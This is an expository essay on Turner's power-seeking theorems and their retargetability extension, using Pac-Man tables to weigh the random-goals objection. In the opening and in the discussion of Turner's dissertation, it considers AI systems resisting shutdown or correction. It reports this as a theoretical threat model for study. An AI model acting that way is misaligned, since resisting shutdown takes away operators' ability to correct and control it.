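# Parametric retargetability and the random-goals objection to power-seeking theorems

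## What do the power-seeking theorems say, and why do critics call their goals random?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions are best across many possible goals. They come from AI safety research and make precise an older idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that the same few intermediate steps help with a wide range of final goals. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible and will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. Staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open seem to be useful for many goals in the same way. If they are, an advanced AI system with a slightly wrong goal might have reason to resist its operators when they try to switch it off.

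The theorems define "a wide range of goals" in a way that lets us count them. Critics mostly accept the counting but question its relevance to real AI systems, because engineers choose those systems' goals and training shapes them. Their criticism, called the random-goals objection, is that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence about systems whose goals nobody picks at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later restated the result for any retargetable decision procedure. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs can redirect its choices from one group of outcomes to another. Judging whether this version escapes the objection requires understanding the original theorem.

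### Options before goals

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total. An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. At γ = 1, the theorems rank policies by average reward per step, so only where the agent ends up matters.

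The theorems rely on separating the environment from the goal. Even without a reward function, a policy traces a path through the states, and a record of that path can show how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. A path that goes through s₀, then s₁, and then stays in s₂ forever scores 1 for s₀, γ for s₁ and γ²/(1 − γ) for s₂. Multiplying each state's score by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value under that reward function. F(s) is the full list of such records available from state s, so it describes the agent's options at s without depending on any goal.

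The theorems' set-up restricts what can count as a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists as a limitation that the theorems assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards earned at separate times.

Power, in this framework, is average optimal value. Take a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each reward function R, work out the value V*(s, γ) that an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, and average the results over D. With two adjustments, the definition is:

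POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose that from s the agent can move to any of k states and must then stay there, and that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Power at s is then the expected maximum of k draws, which is k/(k + 1). That gives 1/2 with one destination, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

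This formula does not include other people. An agent has high power if it is well placed to achieve many different goals, whether or not anyone else loses as a result.

### "Contains a copy" and "most"

In 2021 Turner, now with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, published the general theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The theorem compares states, or actions, by the options they leave open. F(s), the set of options at state s, contains a copy of F(s′) if some permutation of the states turns every option in F(s′) into an option in F(s). The permutation must swap certain pairs of states and leave the rest alone. The theorem allows this relabelling because two states usually lead to different places, so it would be too strict to require that everything available from s′ also be available from s.

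Turner and colleagues illustrate the condition with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two inner positions, and the agent cannot come back out. It can settle in either inner position on the right, but in only one on the left. Swapping every state on the left with its mirror image on the right turns each path through the left room into a possible path through the right room. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left room's options, and it also lets the agent settle in the upper position, which the left room does not.

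The definition of "most" relies on orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of variants that permutations produce by assigning the same numbers to the states in every possible arrangement. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, formed by relabeling the states in every reward function it covers. State s has more power than s′ for most distributions if, for every distribution D, at least as many members of D's orbit give s strictly more power as give s′ strictly more power. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the orbit's members, in which those that give the two states equal power abstain.

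The central result compares the power of two states. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) (strictly, of those options in F(s′) that are uniquely best for some reward function), then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate. A companion result covers actions. If two actions lead into regions that the agent cannot otherwise reach, and the options after the first contain a copy of the options after the second, then the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. "Most" allows ties here, but if the larger set has an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim fails.

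Requiring an exact copy is a strong condition, and Turner called it "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The condition is easier to meet for far-sighted agents. When only average reward counts, the route an agent takes doesn't matter, so one need only compare the states or cycles in which it can come to rest. For any single resting state, far-sighted optimal policies therefore tend to end up somewhere else, provided the agent has somewhere else to go. This is as true of the middle of a room as it is of shutdown. But an agent that enters shutdown cannot leave, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter at all.

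The optimal action is not always the one that gives an agent the most power. On AXRP, Turner described an agent that can teleport to any place on Earth except one. Upgrading the teleporter to reach that place would increase the agent's power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to go there immediately without upgrading. Turner and colleagues also built a small environment to prove the point. In it, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The claim that "optimal policies tend to seek power" therefore holds where the copy conditions are met, but it does not hold everywhere and is not true by definition.

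### Six goals for Pac-Man

The whole argument fits into a table with six rows. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose the player's next move decides between three final outcomes. Going left means death by a ghost. Going right means survival, after which Pac-Man can end up with a cherry or with an apple. Put the ghost in a set A and the two fruits in a set B. The agent has a utility function, a number for each final outcome, and brings about the outcome with the highest number. Turner and Tadepalli start with a utility function that gives 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and list its whole orbit:

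| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival (cherry) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival (cherry) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival (apple) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival (apple) |

Survival is optimal in four rows and death in two, because the utility of 10 can be assigned to any of three outcomes and two of them are fruit. The proof uses a different argument, which also works when nobody can write out the table. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns any utility function that makes death optimal into one that makes the cherry optimal, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So the orbit has at least as many survival rows as death rows. Swapping the ghost and the apple instead produces a second set of survival rows of the same size, which doesn't overlap with the first because the apple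 is optimal in these rows. There are therefore at least two survival rows for every death row.

In the other direction, no single swap turns every survival-favouring utility function into a death-favouring one. For example, swapping ghost and cherry in the last row gives 5, 0, 10, and the apple still has the highest utility. No swap can work for every function because there are more survival-favouring functions than death-favouring ones, and a swap never turns two different functions into the same one.

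The particular numbers hardly matter. If the starting numbers are 10, 0, 0, the orbit shrinks to three rows, one for death and two for survival. The proportions depend on how many outcomes lie on each side, and in the full game the player who stays alive can still reach thousands of resting points. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that there are at least as many survival rows as death rows. The 2021 paper raised the question of whether more suitable swaps would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do, under conditions that ensure the swapped versions are all distinct.

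### The theorem does not assume uniform goals

The 2021 theorem holds for any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function, so it also covers individual goals. People often think it assumes a uniform distribution, with every reward function equally likely. The 2019 version came close to this, because Turner drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Its results therefore applied to an agent whose goal was random.

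The theorem concerns the whole orbit of a distribution, so a lopsided distribution can still favour death. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that Pac-Man's utilities are those of the table's top row (10, 5, 0), and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the fourth row (0, 10, 5). On these beliefs, Pac-Man will probably choose death. Relabelling the outcomes in all six ways produces six distributions. Four of them give survival a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the other two, including the engineer's, give death 90 per cent.

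If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the overall reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A claim about most distributions in the orbit is then a claim about that one distribution, and it gives an ordinary probability. For example, with three outcomes and continuous rewards of this kind, Pac-Man's best outcome is a fruit with probability 2/3. This is a special case of the theorem, which does not require rewards to be independent and identically distributed.

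### From a count to a forecast

The random-goals objection still applies after this correction. Critics who make the best version of it accept every theorem above and point out that "most" is a count, while a prediction needs probabilities. Converting the count into probabilities requires specifying how much weight each member of the orbit gets.

In the table, the chance that survival is optimal depends on how the six rows are weighted. With equal weight on every row, it is 2/3. With 45 per cent on each of the two death rows and 2.5 per cent on each of the others, it falls to 1/10, even though survival is still optimal in four of the six rows. The same problem arises when we count distributions over goals instead of goals. If an engineer is 90 per cent sure of the top row, which is a death row, four of the six rearrangements of that belief favour survival, but this is no evidence about whether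 the belief is correct.

This argument works as long as the process that produces goals treats outcomes differently, so that some arrangements of the same numbers are more likely than others. We should expect that even if designers fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. These differences in likelihood could also favor survival. Pac-Man's designers wrote a score that rewards a player for staying alive, and a system trained on it would have more reason to avoid ghosts than the table suggests. The objection therefore leaves open whether power-seeking is likely, and shows only that the count alone cannot settle the question.

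Turner and colleagues were aware of the gap. They note that their voting analogy gives every orbit member equal weight, though one might expect some members to turn up more often in practice. They also write that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to lead to power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", and concede that such information exists, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to specify an orbit member that does not encourage the bad kind of power-seeking.

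This reply has some merit. The theorem holds in every orbit, so no set of numbers is safe under every assignment to outcomes, and a designer has to get the assignment right. But how often designers get it wrong, and in which direction, depends on the designers and their training methods, and can't be worked out by permuting states.

Some claims about the theorems go further than a count of goals supports. Asked on AXRP what "tend" meant, Turner explained it as what one would expect "if you spun up some random goal", which is the picture that critics reject. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went from the premise that most of the goals an agent could have clash with human ones to the conclusion that it "would very probably resist correction". Going from "most" to "very probably" requires weighting the goals by how likely the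 agent is to have them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this step because an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Turner was more cautious elsewhere in the AXRP interview, saying that the 2021 paper should not by itself change anyone's view of real-world AI risk by much, but for different reasons. The paper deals with optimal policies and agents that can observe everything, while real systems are not optimal and cannot observe everything.

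Turner and Tadepalli set out to remove those assumptions. They count settings of a parameter θ, which can be a utility function, the reward function that engineers use in training, or a number from 1 to 6 that doesn't represent a goal. The 2021 definition of "most" becomes a special case. When θ is a training reward function, it is an input that somebody chooses, regardless of what the trained system goes on to pursue, so they are no longer counting the possible goals of an optimal agent. This leaves open whether weights are still needed, now for the parameters instead of the goals.

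## What makes a decision procedure retargetable?

In the Pac-Man table, the agent survives in four of the six rows because swapping two utilities changes which outcome it chooses. An agent that always chose the outcome with the *lowest* utility would also end up with a fruit in four rows. The result depends on whether changing an input redirects the procedure, not on whether the agent chooses well. Turner and Tadepalli needed an exact definition of "redirects" before they could prove anything about it.

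### From a robot and a vase to a parameter

The word "retargetability" comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which is about physical systems in general. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to reach a small set of target configurations from many different starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target and leave it an optimizing system. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few of its memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally isn't, because no microscopic change will make it roll to another place. Flint puts trees in between, because making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

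Turner took up the idea in a 2021 blog post about satisficers, agents that settle for any option above some threshold. Until that summer, Turner had thought that the power-seeking theorems applied only to optimal agents. The post showed that they also hold for satisficers, because changing a satisficer's utility function redirects its choices. Turner dropped Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic and asked only that it alter a single parameter of the procedure that selects the agent's policy. In their 2022 paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Turner and Tadepalli no longer required that parameter to be a utility function.

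Flint's robot is still optimizing after someone edits its memory, but Turner and Tadepalli's later version of the idea doesn't require any optimizing, before or after the change.

### One permutation for every parameter

Here f(B | θ) is the value that a procedure gives to B when its parameter is θ, usually the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in B. A parameter θ favours B if f(B | θ) is greater than f(A | θ), and favours A if it is smaller. The proofs require permutations that act on the parameters, but f doesn't have to be a probability, and A and B don't have to be sets of outcomes. S_d is the set of all permutations of d items, and φ·θ is the parameter that results from applying the permutation φ to θ.

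The basic definition assumes that permuting a parameter in Θ always gives another parameter in Θ. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if S_d contains a permutation φ such that, for every θ in Θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every A-favouring parameter into a B-favouring one. This is stricter than being steerable in the everyday sense. For example, a dial might have six settings, where 1 to 5 produce A and 6 produces B. An operator who doesn't want A can always turn the dial to 6, and for each A setting there is a permutation that swaps it with 6. But no single permutation turns all five A settings into B settings, because it must send them to five different settings and only one produces B. So the dial is easy to steer towards B but isn't retargetable from A to B, and most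 of its settings produce A.

The conclusion that Turner and Tadepalli want is an orbit-level tendency, which they write as f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ_most:Θ f(A | θ). It holds when, for every θ in Θ:

(number of θ′ in θ's orbit with f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)) ≥ n × (number of θ′ in θ's orbit with f(B | θ′) < f(A | θ′)).

Only orbit members inside Θ count, and parameters that give A and B equal values count for neither. The inequality must hold in each orbit separately, so a large majority in one orbit can't make up for a shortfall in another. Simple retargetability guarantees the inequality for n = 1, which means that in each orbit at least as many parameters favor B as favor A.

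### Getting n for one

A larger majority needs more permutations. A procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, one can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every A-favouring parameter θᴬ in θ's orbit:

1. **Each permutation flips the choice.** For every i, f(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < f(B | φᵢ·θᴬ).
2. **The result is an allowed parameter.** For every i, φᵢ·θᴬ is in Θ.
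3. **The results are distinct.** If i ≠ j, then φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ for every A-favouring θ′ in the same orbit.

Different orbits may use different permutations, but within an orbit the same n permutations have to work for every A-favouring parameter.

The condition about allowed parameters matters when Θ excludes some utility functions. Suppose the designers of the Pac-Man agent would only use a utility function that ranks the cherry above the apple. That leaves three of the table's six rows: (10, 5, 0), which favours death, and (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), which favour survival. Swapping ghost and cherry in the death row gives (5, 10, 0), which is allowed. Swapping ghost and apple gives (0, 5, 10), which is not allowed, but a permutation doesn't have to be a swap. Moving the ghost's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost gives (0, 10, 5), so the procedure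 is still 2-retargetable. If the designers allowed only the two death rows, no permutation would turn either into an allowed row that favours survival, and the theorem would imply nothing about survival.

The distinctness condition prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the problem with an artificial procedure that takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3, assigned to ghost, cherry and apple in some order. It favours death for the orders (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival for the other three. Swapping the ghost's number with either the cherry's or the apple's turns every death order into a survival order. Both swaps produce the same three survival orders, so counting their results separately would suggest two survival orders for each death order, when the true split is three against three. For instance, (3, 1, 2) comes from (1, 3, 2) by the cherry swap and from (2, 1,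 3) by the apple swap.

The theorem is that, under these three conditions, every n-retargetable procedure has an orbit-level tendency of strength n. To prove this, take any orbit, and let O_A be the set of its members that favour A and O_B the set of those that favour B. Both sets are finite because d items have d! permutations.

- Each φᵢ sends every member of O_A to a member of O_B. It flips the choice, the result is in Θ, and permuting a parameter never takes it out of its orbit.
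- Like the Pac-Man swaps, each φᵢ sends different members of O_A to different places, because one can undo a permutation. So the image φᵢ(O_A) is exactly as large as O_A.
- By the distinctness condition, the n images don't overlap.

O_B therefore contains n separate copies of O_A:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁(O_A)| + … + |φₙ(O_A)| = n|O_A|.

This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is, what it wants or what its environment looks like. Those facts matter only for checking whether a particular procedure meets the conditions.

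A lemma turns the ratio into a share of the orbit. In an orbit, let a be the number of parameters that favour A, b the number that favour B and t the number of ties. The share that favours B at least weakly is (b + t)/(a + b + t). This is at least n/(n + 1) whenever b + t ≥ na, which holds because the theorem gives b ≥ na. So at least half of each orbit weakly favours B when n = 1, at least two-thirds when n = 2, and at least 99 per cent when n = 99.

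"Weakly" allows for ties. A procedure that tosses a fair coin between A and B produces a tie at every parameter, so every parameter weakly favours both A and B.

### A number, a random pick and a stubborn agent

Turner and Tadepalli try out the definition on three toy procedures for Pac-Man, with death in A and the two fruits in B.

Suppose a decision procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter, picks A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B, the option in which the agent survives. The six numbers form a single orbit. Swapping 1 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 gives five permutations, and each turns the only A-favouring number into a different B-favouring one. The procedure is therefore 5-retargetable, and five-sixths of its parameters favour survival.

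A parameter such as the number 4 doesn't rank the outcomes, and someone can use it to steer an agent that doesn't want anything. The theorem therefore makes no assumption about random goals, since it doesn't mention goals.

But the same example shows that the theorem has little to do with the number of outcomes. Survival gets a majority of five to one here, although there are only two fruits for one ghost. If the procedure is rewired so that 1 picks B and every other number picks A, the same theorem gives death the majority of five to one, although there are still two fruits and one ghost. The majority is of parameters, so concluding that a procedure tends towards the larger set of *outcomes* requires a further premise that ties parameters to outcomes. A utility function supplies this premise, unlike a bare dial, because it gives each outcome its own number and permuting the outcomes permutes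 those numbers.

Another of the toy procedures ignores its parameter and gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, so B has probability 2/3 at every parameter. Since no parameter favours A, the permutations have nothing to flip, and the procedure counts as n-retargetable for every n. It picks its destination at random, which Turner and Tadepalli distinguish from moving at random by comparing driving to a randomly chosen place with turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would probably run into a ghost soon.

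The stubborn procedure picks A whatever its parameter is. Permuting the parameter never makes it pick B, so the procedure is not retargetable from A to B.

The random and stubborn procedures both ignore their parameters, but only the random one is retargetable. A procedure that always picked B would be retargetable too. The formal term is therefore broader than the ordinary word. It covers procedures that switch from A to B when the parameter changes, and also procedures that never favoured A. Only the first kind fits the informal argument that usefulness brings danger because people can point a useful system at many different tasks.

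### The process and the policy

For agents that learn their behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. The process takes in a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and yields a probability distribution over policies, since training usually involves chance. Each policy, together with the environment and the starting state, yields a distribution over trajectories, the paths the agent may take. Averaging over the policies gives the probability that training with θ leads to a trajectory in A, and likewise for B. Retargetability concerns how these probabilities change with θ. A policy seeks power if its actions lead to states with high average optimal value, the measure of power from the earlier theorems.

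Retargetability and power-seeking don't always occur together. If someone trains a Pac-Man agent to avoid ghosts and then freezes it, so that no later input changes its behaviour, its policy may still seek power. A very retargetable training process can also produce an agent that walks straight into the ghost, if the reward function makes death optimal. The title of the 2022 paper says that retargetable decision-makers "tend to seek power", which refers to a tendency across parameter settings, not a disposition that each trained agent has and sometimes fails to act on.

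The theorem also doesn't involve power. It compares A with B whatever they are. In his doctoral dissertation, Turner explains the same result with a procedure that draws cards from one of two boxes, and drawing from box B is not a way of seeking power. In Pac-Man, the label "power-seeking" fits because of how the game works, since the player has to stay alive to reach either fruit. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore takes separate arguments that the training process is retargetable from A to B and that reaching B requires power.

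### When "most" goes round in a circle

If most parameters favour B over A, and most favour C over B, it seems natural to conclude that most favour C over A. This doesn't follow. A forum user who writes as paulom found a counterexample after Turner posted the paper online. It has three options and three parameter settings, which permutations can rearrange freely:

| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
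| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 1 beats option 2 by two settings to one, because it is ahead in the second column (2 against 1) and the third (3 against 2) and behind in the first (1 against 3). Option 2 beats option 3 by the same score, because it is ahead in the first column (3 against 2) and the third (2 against 1) and behind in the second (1 against 3). But option 3 also beats option 1, because it is ahead in the first column (2 against 1) and the second (3 against 2) and behind in the third (1 against 3).

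The theorem applies to each of these majorities. For example, only the first setting favours option 2 over option 1, and swapping it with either of the other settings reverses the order, so the procedure is 2-retargetable from option 2 to option 1. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Turner and Tadepalli had proved only a limited kind of transitivity. If most parameters favour B over A, raising B's value or lowering A's at any of the parameters preserves that majority.

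All three comparisons are correct, so the cycle doesn't refute the theorem. But it means that one can't use the relation to rank several groups of outcomes by how strongly a procedure tends towards them.

Cycles are possible because the relation counts how many parameters favour each side but ignores by how much. That can mislead even when there are only two options. Suppose a procedure picks A with probability 1 at setting 1, and at settings 2 and 3 picks B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Two of the three settings favour B, and the procedure is 2-retargetable from A to B. Yet if all three settings are equally likely, it picks A 60 per cent of the time. So an orbit-level tendency towards B doesn't always make B the likelier result, even if every member of the orbit is equally likely.

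Paulom proposes fixing this by adding up the values instead of counting wins. The revised definition excludes the parameters in each orbit where A and B tie, and requires the sum of f(B | θ′) over the rest to be at least n times the sum of f(A | θ′). With n = 1 this relation is transitive. Ties add the same amount to both sums, so excluding them doesn't change which is larger, and the relation compares each option's total over the orbit. In the table above every row adds up to 6, so the three options are equal.

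The stronger conclusion requires a stronger premise, which paulom calls scalar-retargetability. If A is ahead of B by some margin c at a parameter, then the permutation must put B ahead by at least c. The procedure that picks A 60 per cent of the time does not meet this condition, because A leads by 1 at the first setting and B never leads by more than 0.2.

The original relation is already transitive for functions that only take the values 0 and 1. Paulom pointed this out in *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a later post that applies similar mathematics to which information agents prefer to keep. Every win for such functions is by exactly 1, so for n = 1 counting wins gives the same answer as comparing totals, and transitivity also holds for larger n. The Pac-Man table can't produce cycles, because its function only records whether a set contains an optimal outcome. This guarantee doesn't extend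 to procedures that choose with intermediate probabilities, as many training processes do. Paulom first guessed that many or all of the main power-seeking results would satisfy the stronger relation unchanged, but later thought the cases beyond optimality might be harder and left them open.

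## Which kinds of decision-making does the theorem cover?

In the Pac-Man example, agents that maximise utility and agents that minimise it are both retargetable from death to survival. Checking the theorem's conditions separately for every possible rule would be impractical, so Turner and Tadepalli prove that the conditions hold for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. They call such rules EU-determined. Examples include maximising expected utility and always taking the third-best option.

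### Lotteries and copies

Actions often have uncertain results, so the theorem describes each option as an outcome lottery, a list of every outcome's probability. With the outcomes in the order ghost, cherry, apple, certain death is (1, 0, 0), a sure cherry is (0, 1, 0), and a coin toss between the fruits is (0, ½, ½). A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. C is the set of lotteries the agent can choose from, and A and B are now two groups of lotteries within C.

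The theorem also needs a precise sense in which B is larger than A. B contains n copies of A if there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ of the outcomes such that:

- each φᵢ only swaps pairs of outcomes, so that applying it twice changes nothing;
- each φᵢ turns A into a set Bᵢ that lies inside B;
- each φᵢ leaves the other copies as they were, so φᵢ·Bⱼ = Bⱼ whenever i ≠ j.

In Pac-Man, swapping ghost and cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} alone, while swapping ghost and apple turns {ghost} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} alone. The set of two fruits therefore contains two copies of {ghost}. When A and B consist of sure outcomes and together make up C, B always contains at least as many copies of A as the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. For example, if A has three outcomes and B has ten, B contains three copies of A.

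When options have uncertain outcomes, the tendency can fail even if B has more options than A. Suppose the agent can die for certain (A) or take one of two gambles (B). One gamble gives a cherry with probability 0.7 and an apple with probability 0.3, and the other has the odds reversed. No relabelling of outcomes turns a certainty into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A. If a maximiser assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the ghost, cherry and apple in some order, death is optimal whenever the ghost gets 10 or 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 0.7 × 10 = 7. This happens in four of the six rows.

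The permutations must also leave C as a whole unchanged. Otherwise relabelling would change which options are available, and a rule's choice can depend on all of them. For example, add a coin toss between ghost and cherry, (½, ½, 0), to the three sure outcomes. Swapping ghost and cherry leaves this lottery unchanged, but swapping ghost and apple turns it into a coin toss between the fruits, which isn't available. Only one permutation now qualifies, so the theorem guarantees one survival row per death row instead of two. If the utilities are 10, 6 and 0, an agent that takes the third-best of its four options does no better than this, getting a fruit in one row, the ghost in one row, and the coin toss in the other four.

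### Why expected utility is enough

The theorem assumes that B contains n copies of A through permutations that leave C unchanged. Let p(X | u) be the probability that the agent chooses an option in X when its utility function is u. If p is EU-determined, then

p(B | u) ≥ⁿ_most:ℝᵈ p(A | u),

where ℝᵈ is the set of all utility functions over the d outcomes. In every orbit, at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A.

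The proof relies on the fact that swapping ghost and cherry in a lottery, and also swapping their utilities, leaves the lottery's expected utility unchanged. Relabelling every option and the utility function together therefore gives an EU-determined rule the same expected utilities, so it makes the corresponding choice. Since relabelling doesn't change C, p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u) = p(X | u).

Suppose u favours A. Replacing u with φᵢ·u swaps the probabilities of A and the copy Bᵢ. Bᵢ is part of B, so B is now at least as likely as A was before, and A is at most as likely as B was before. B is therefore now more likely than A, which satisfies the first condition for n-retargetability. The condition about allowed parameters also holds, because permuting a utility function always gives another member of ℝᵈ. Anyone who restricts the set of utility functions has to check that condition again.

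The remaining condition is that the results be distinct. Suppose u and u′ both favour A, and φ₁·u and φ₂·u′ are the same utility function v. Undoing φ₁ takes v back to u, turns B₁ back into A and leaves B₂ unchanged. Since A is more likely than everything in B under u, B₁ must be more likely than B₂ under v. By the same argument, undoing φ₂ shows that B₂ must be more likely than B₁ under v. These can't both be true, so the results are distinct, and the theorem on n-retargetable procedures gives the ratio.

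Nothing in this proof requires the agent to prefer higher utility to lower.

### Good, bad and careless choosers

Turner and Tadepalli apply the result to several specific rules, the simplest of which are maximising and minimising. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(expected utility / T), where T is called the temperature. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the best option, and at a high one it chooses almost at random. A best-of-k agent draws k options at random, possibly drawing the same one more than once, and takes the best of them. A satisficer chooses at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

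The table gives the probability of survival in Pac-Man when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each row covers two members of the orbit, because swapping the two fruits' utilities does not affect whether the agent survives.

| Ghost's utility | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Best of 2 draws | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | .007 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | .993 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
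| 0 | 1 | 0 | more than .999 | 8/9 | 1 |

The Boltzmann column comes from the weights e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁰ = 1. An outcome worth 10 gets about 99.3 per cent of the total weight and an outcome worth 5 gets about 0.7 per cent. At this temperature the agent is close to a maximiser, and it favours survival in the same four rows. The best-of-two agent is much less reliable, because it misses the best outcome whenever neither draw produces it, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. It still favours survival in those four rows, but by smaller margins.

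The theorem also covers mixtures of decision rules. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or choose Boltzmann-rationally is covered because it still uses only expected utilities.

For all the rules in the table, Turner and Tadepalli also prove the version that counts distributions over utility functions, as the 2021 theorem did. The ratio is now n to one.

### What the satisficer's ties hide

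The satisficer favours survival in only two of its six rows and ties in the other four. In the four ties, the ghost's utility is 10 or 5, so the ghost and one fruit both pass the threshold of 3, and the agent picks each with probability 1/2. In the remaining two rows, the ghost's utility is 0, so only the two fruits pass.

The theorem is still correct, because two rows favour survival and none favours death, and two is at least twice zero. But the ratio is uninformative here, since any multiple of zero is zero. In the caption to their tables, Turner and Tadepalli give the share of rows that strictly favour survival as two-thirds for maximisers, minimisers, Boltzmann agents and satisficers alike. For this satisficer the share is one-third. The theorem guarantees that at least two-thirds of the orbit favours survival *or ties*, and here all six rows do.

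The share of rows that strictly favour survival depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, every outcome passes, the agent picks at random, and all six rows favour survival. At 3, two rows favour survival and the other four are tied. At 7, only the best outcome passes, so the satisficer acts as a maximiser, and four rows favour survival while two favour death. At 11, nothing passes, and the formula gives both survival and death probability zero in every row. The theorem holds in all four cases. So an agent can have an orbit-level tendency towards survival and still be exactly as likely to die as to live under most of its utility functions.

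Averages are steadier than counts here, since every column of the table averages 2/3 (before rounding, for the Boltzmann column). An EU-determined rule treats all three outcomes alike, so each gets the same total probability over the whole orbit, and two of the three are fruit. More generally, if the rule gives each option a probability and the copies don't overlap, B's total over an orbit is at least n times A's. So paulom's stronger relation, which compares totals instead of counting wins, holds for these rules. But these averages weight every row equally, and the theorem doesn't justify that weighting.

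### The limit at quantilisers

The last rule on Turner and Tadepalli's list is quantilising, which requires an added assumption. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a base that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. If a human would be very unlikely to seize control of resources, a quantiliser using this base is less likely to do it, even if its utility function would reward it.

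Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer imitates the base distribution at q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, chooses the best action to which that distribution gives any probability. In between, it never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for quantilisers whose base is uniform over C. Their proof needs a uniform base because relabelling must now leave the base unchanged as well as the set of options. With a uniform base and q = 1/2, the Pac-Man agent picks its best outcome with probability 2/3 and its second-best with probability 1/3, so it favours survival in the usual four rows. Unlike the other results, this one covers single utility functions but not distributions over them.

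A lopsided base can reverse the result. Suppose the base comes from recordings of beginners, who run into the ghost 80 per cent of the time and reach the cherry and the apple 10 per cent of the time each. By Carey's bound, a quantiliser with q = 1/2 picks each fruit at most 20 per cent of the time, so it survives at most 40 per cent of the time. Death is therefore more likely than survival in all six rows. By the same reasoning, whenever A and B together make up C and the base gives B a total probability below q/2, no utility function makes B more likely than A.

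Such a rule isn't EU-determined, because the base gives each option a fixed weight regardless of its utility. The protection also depends on q. If the beginners' quantiliser picks from the top tenth instead of the top half, the better fruit makes up all of that tenth whenever it has higher utility than the ghost. Survival is then certain in four rows, so the tendency returns.

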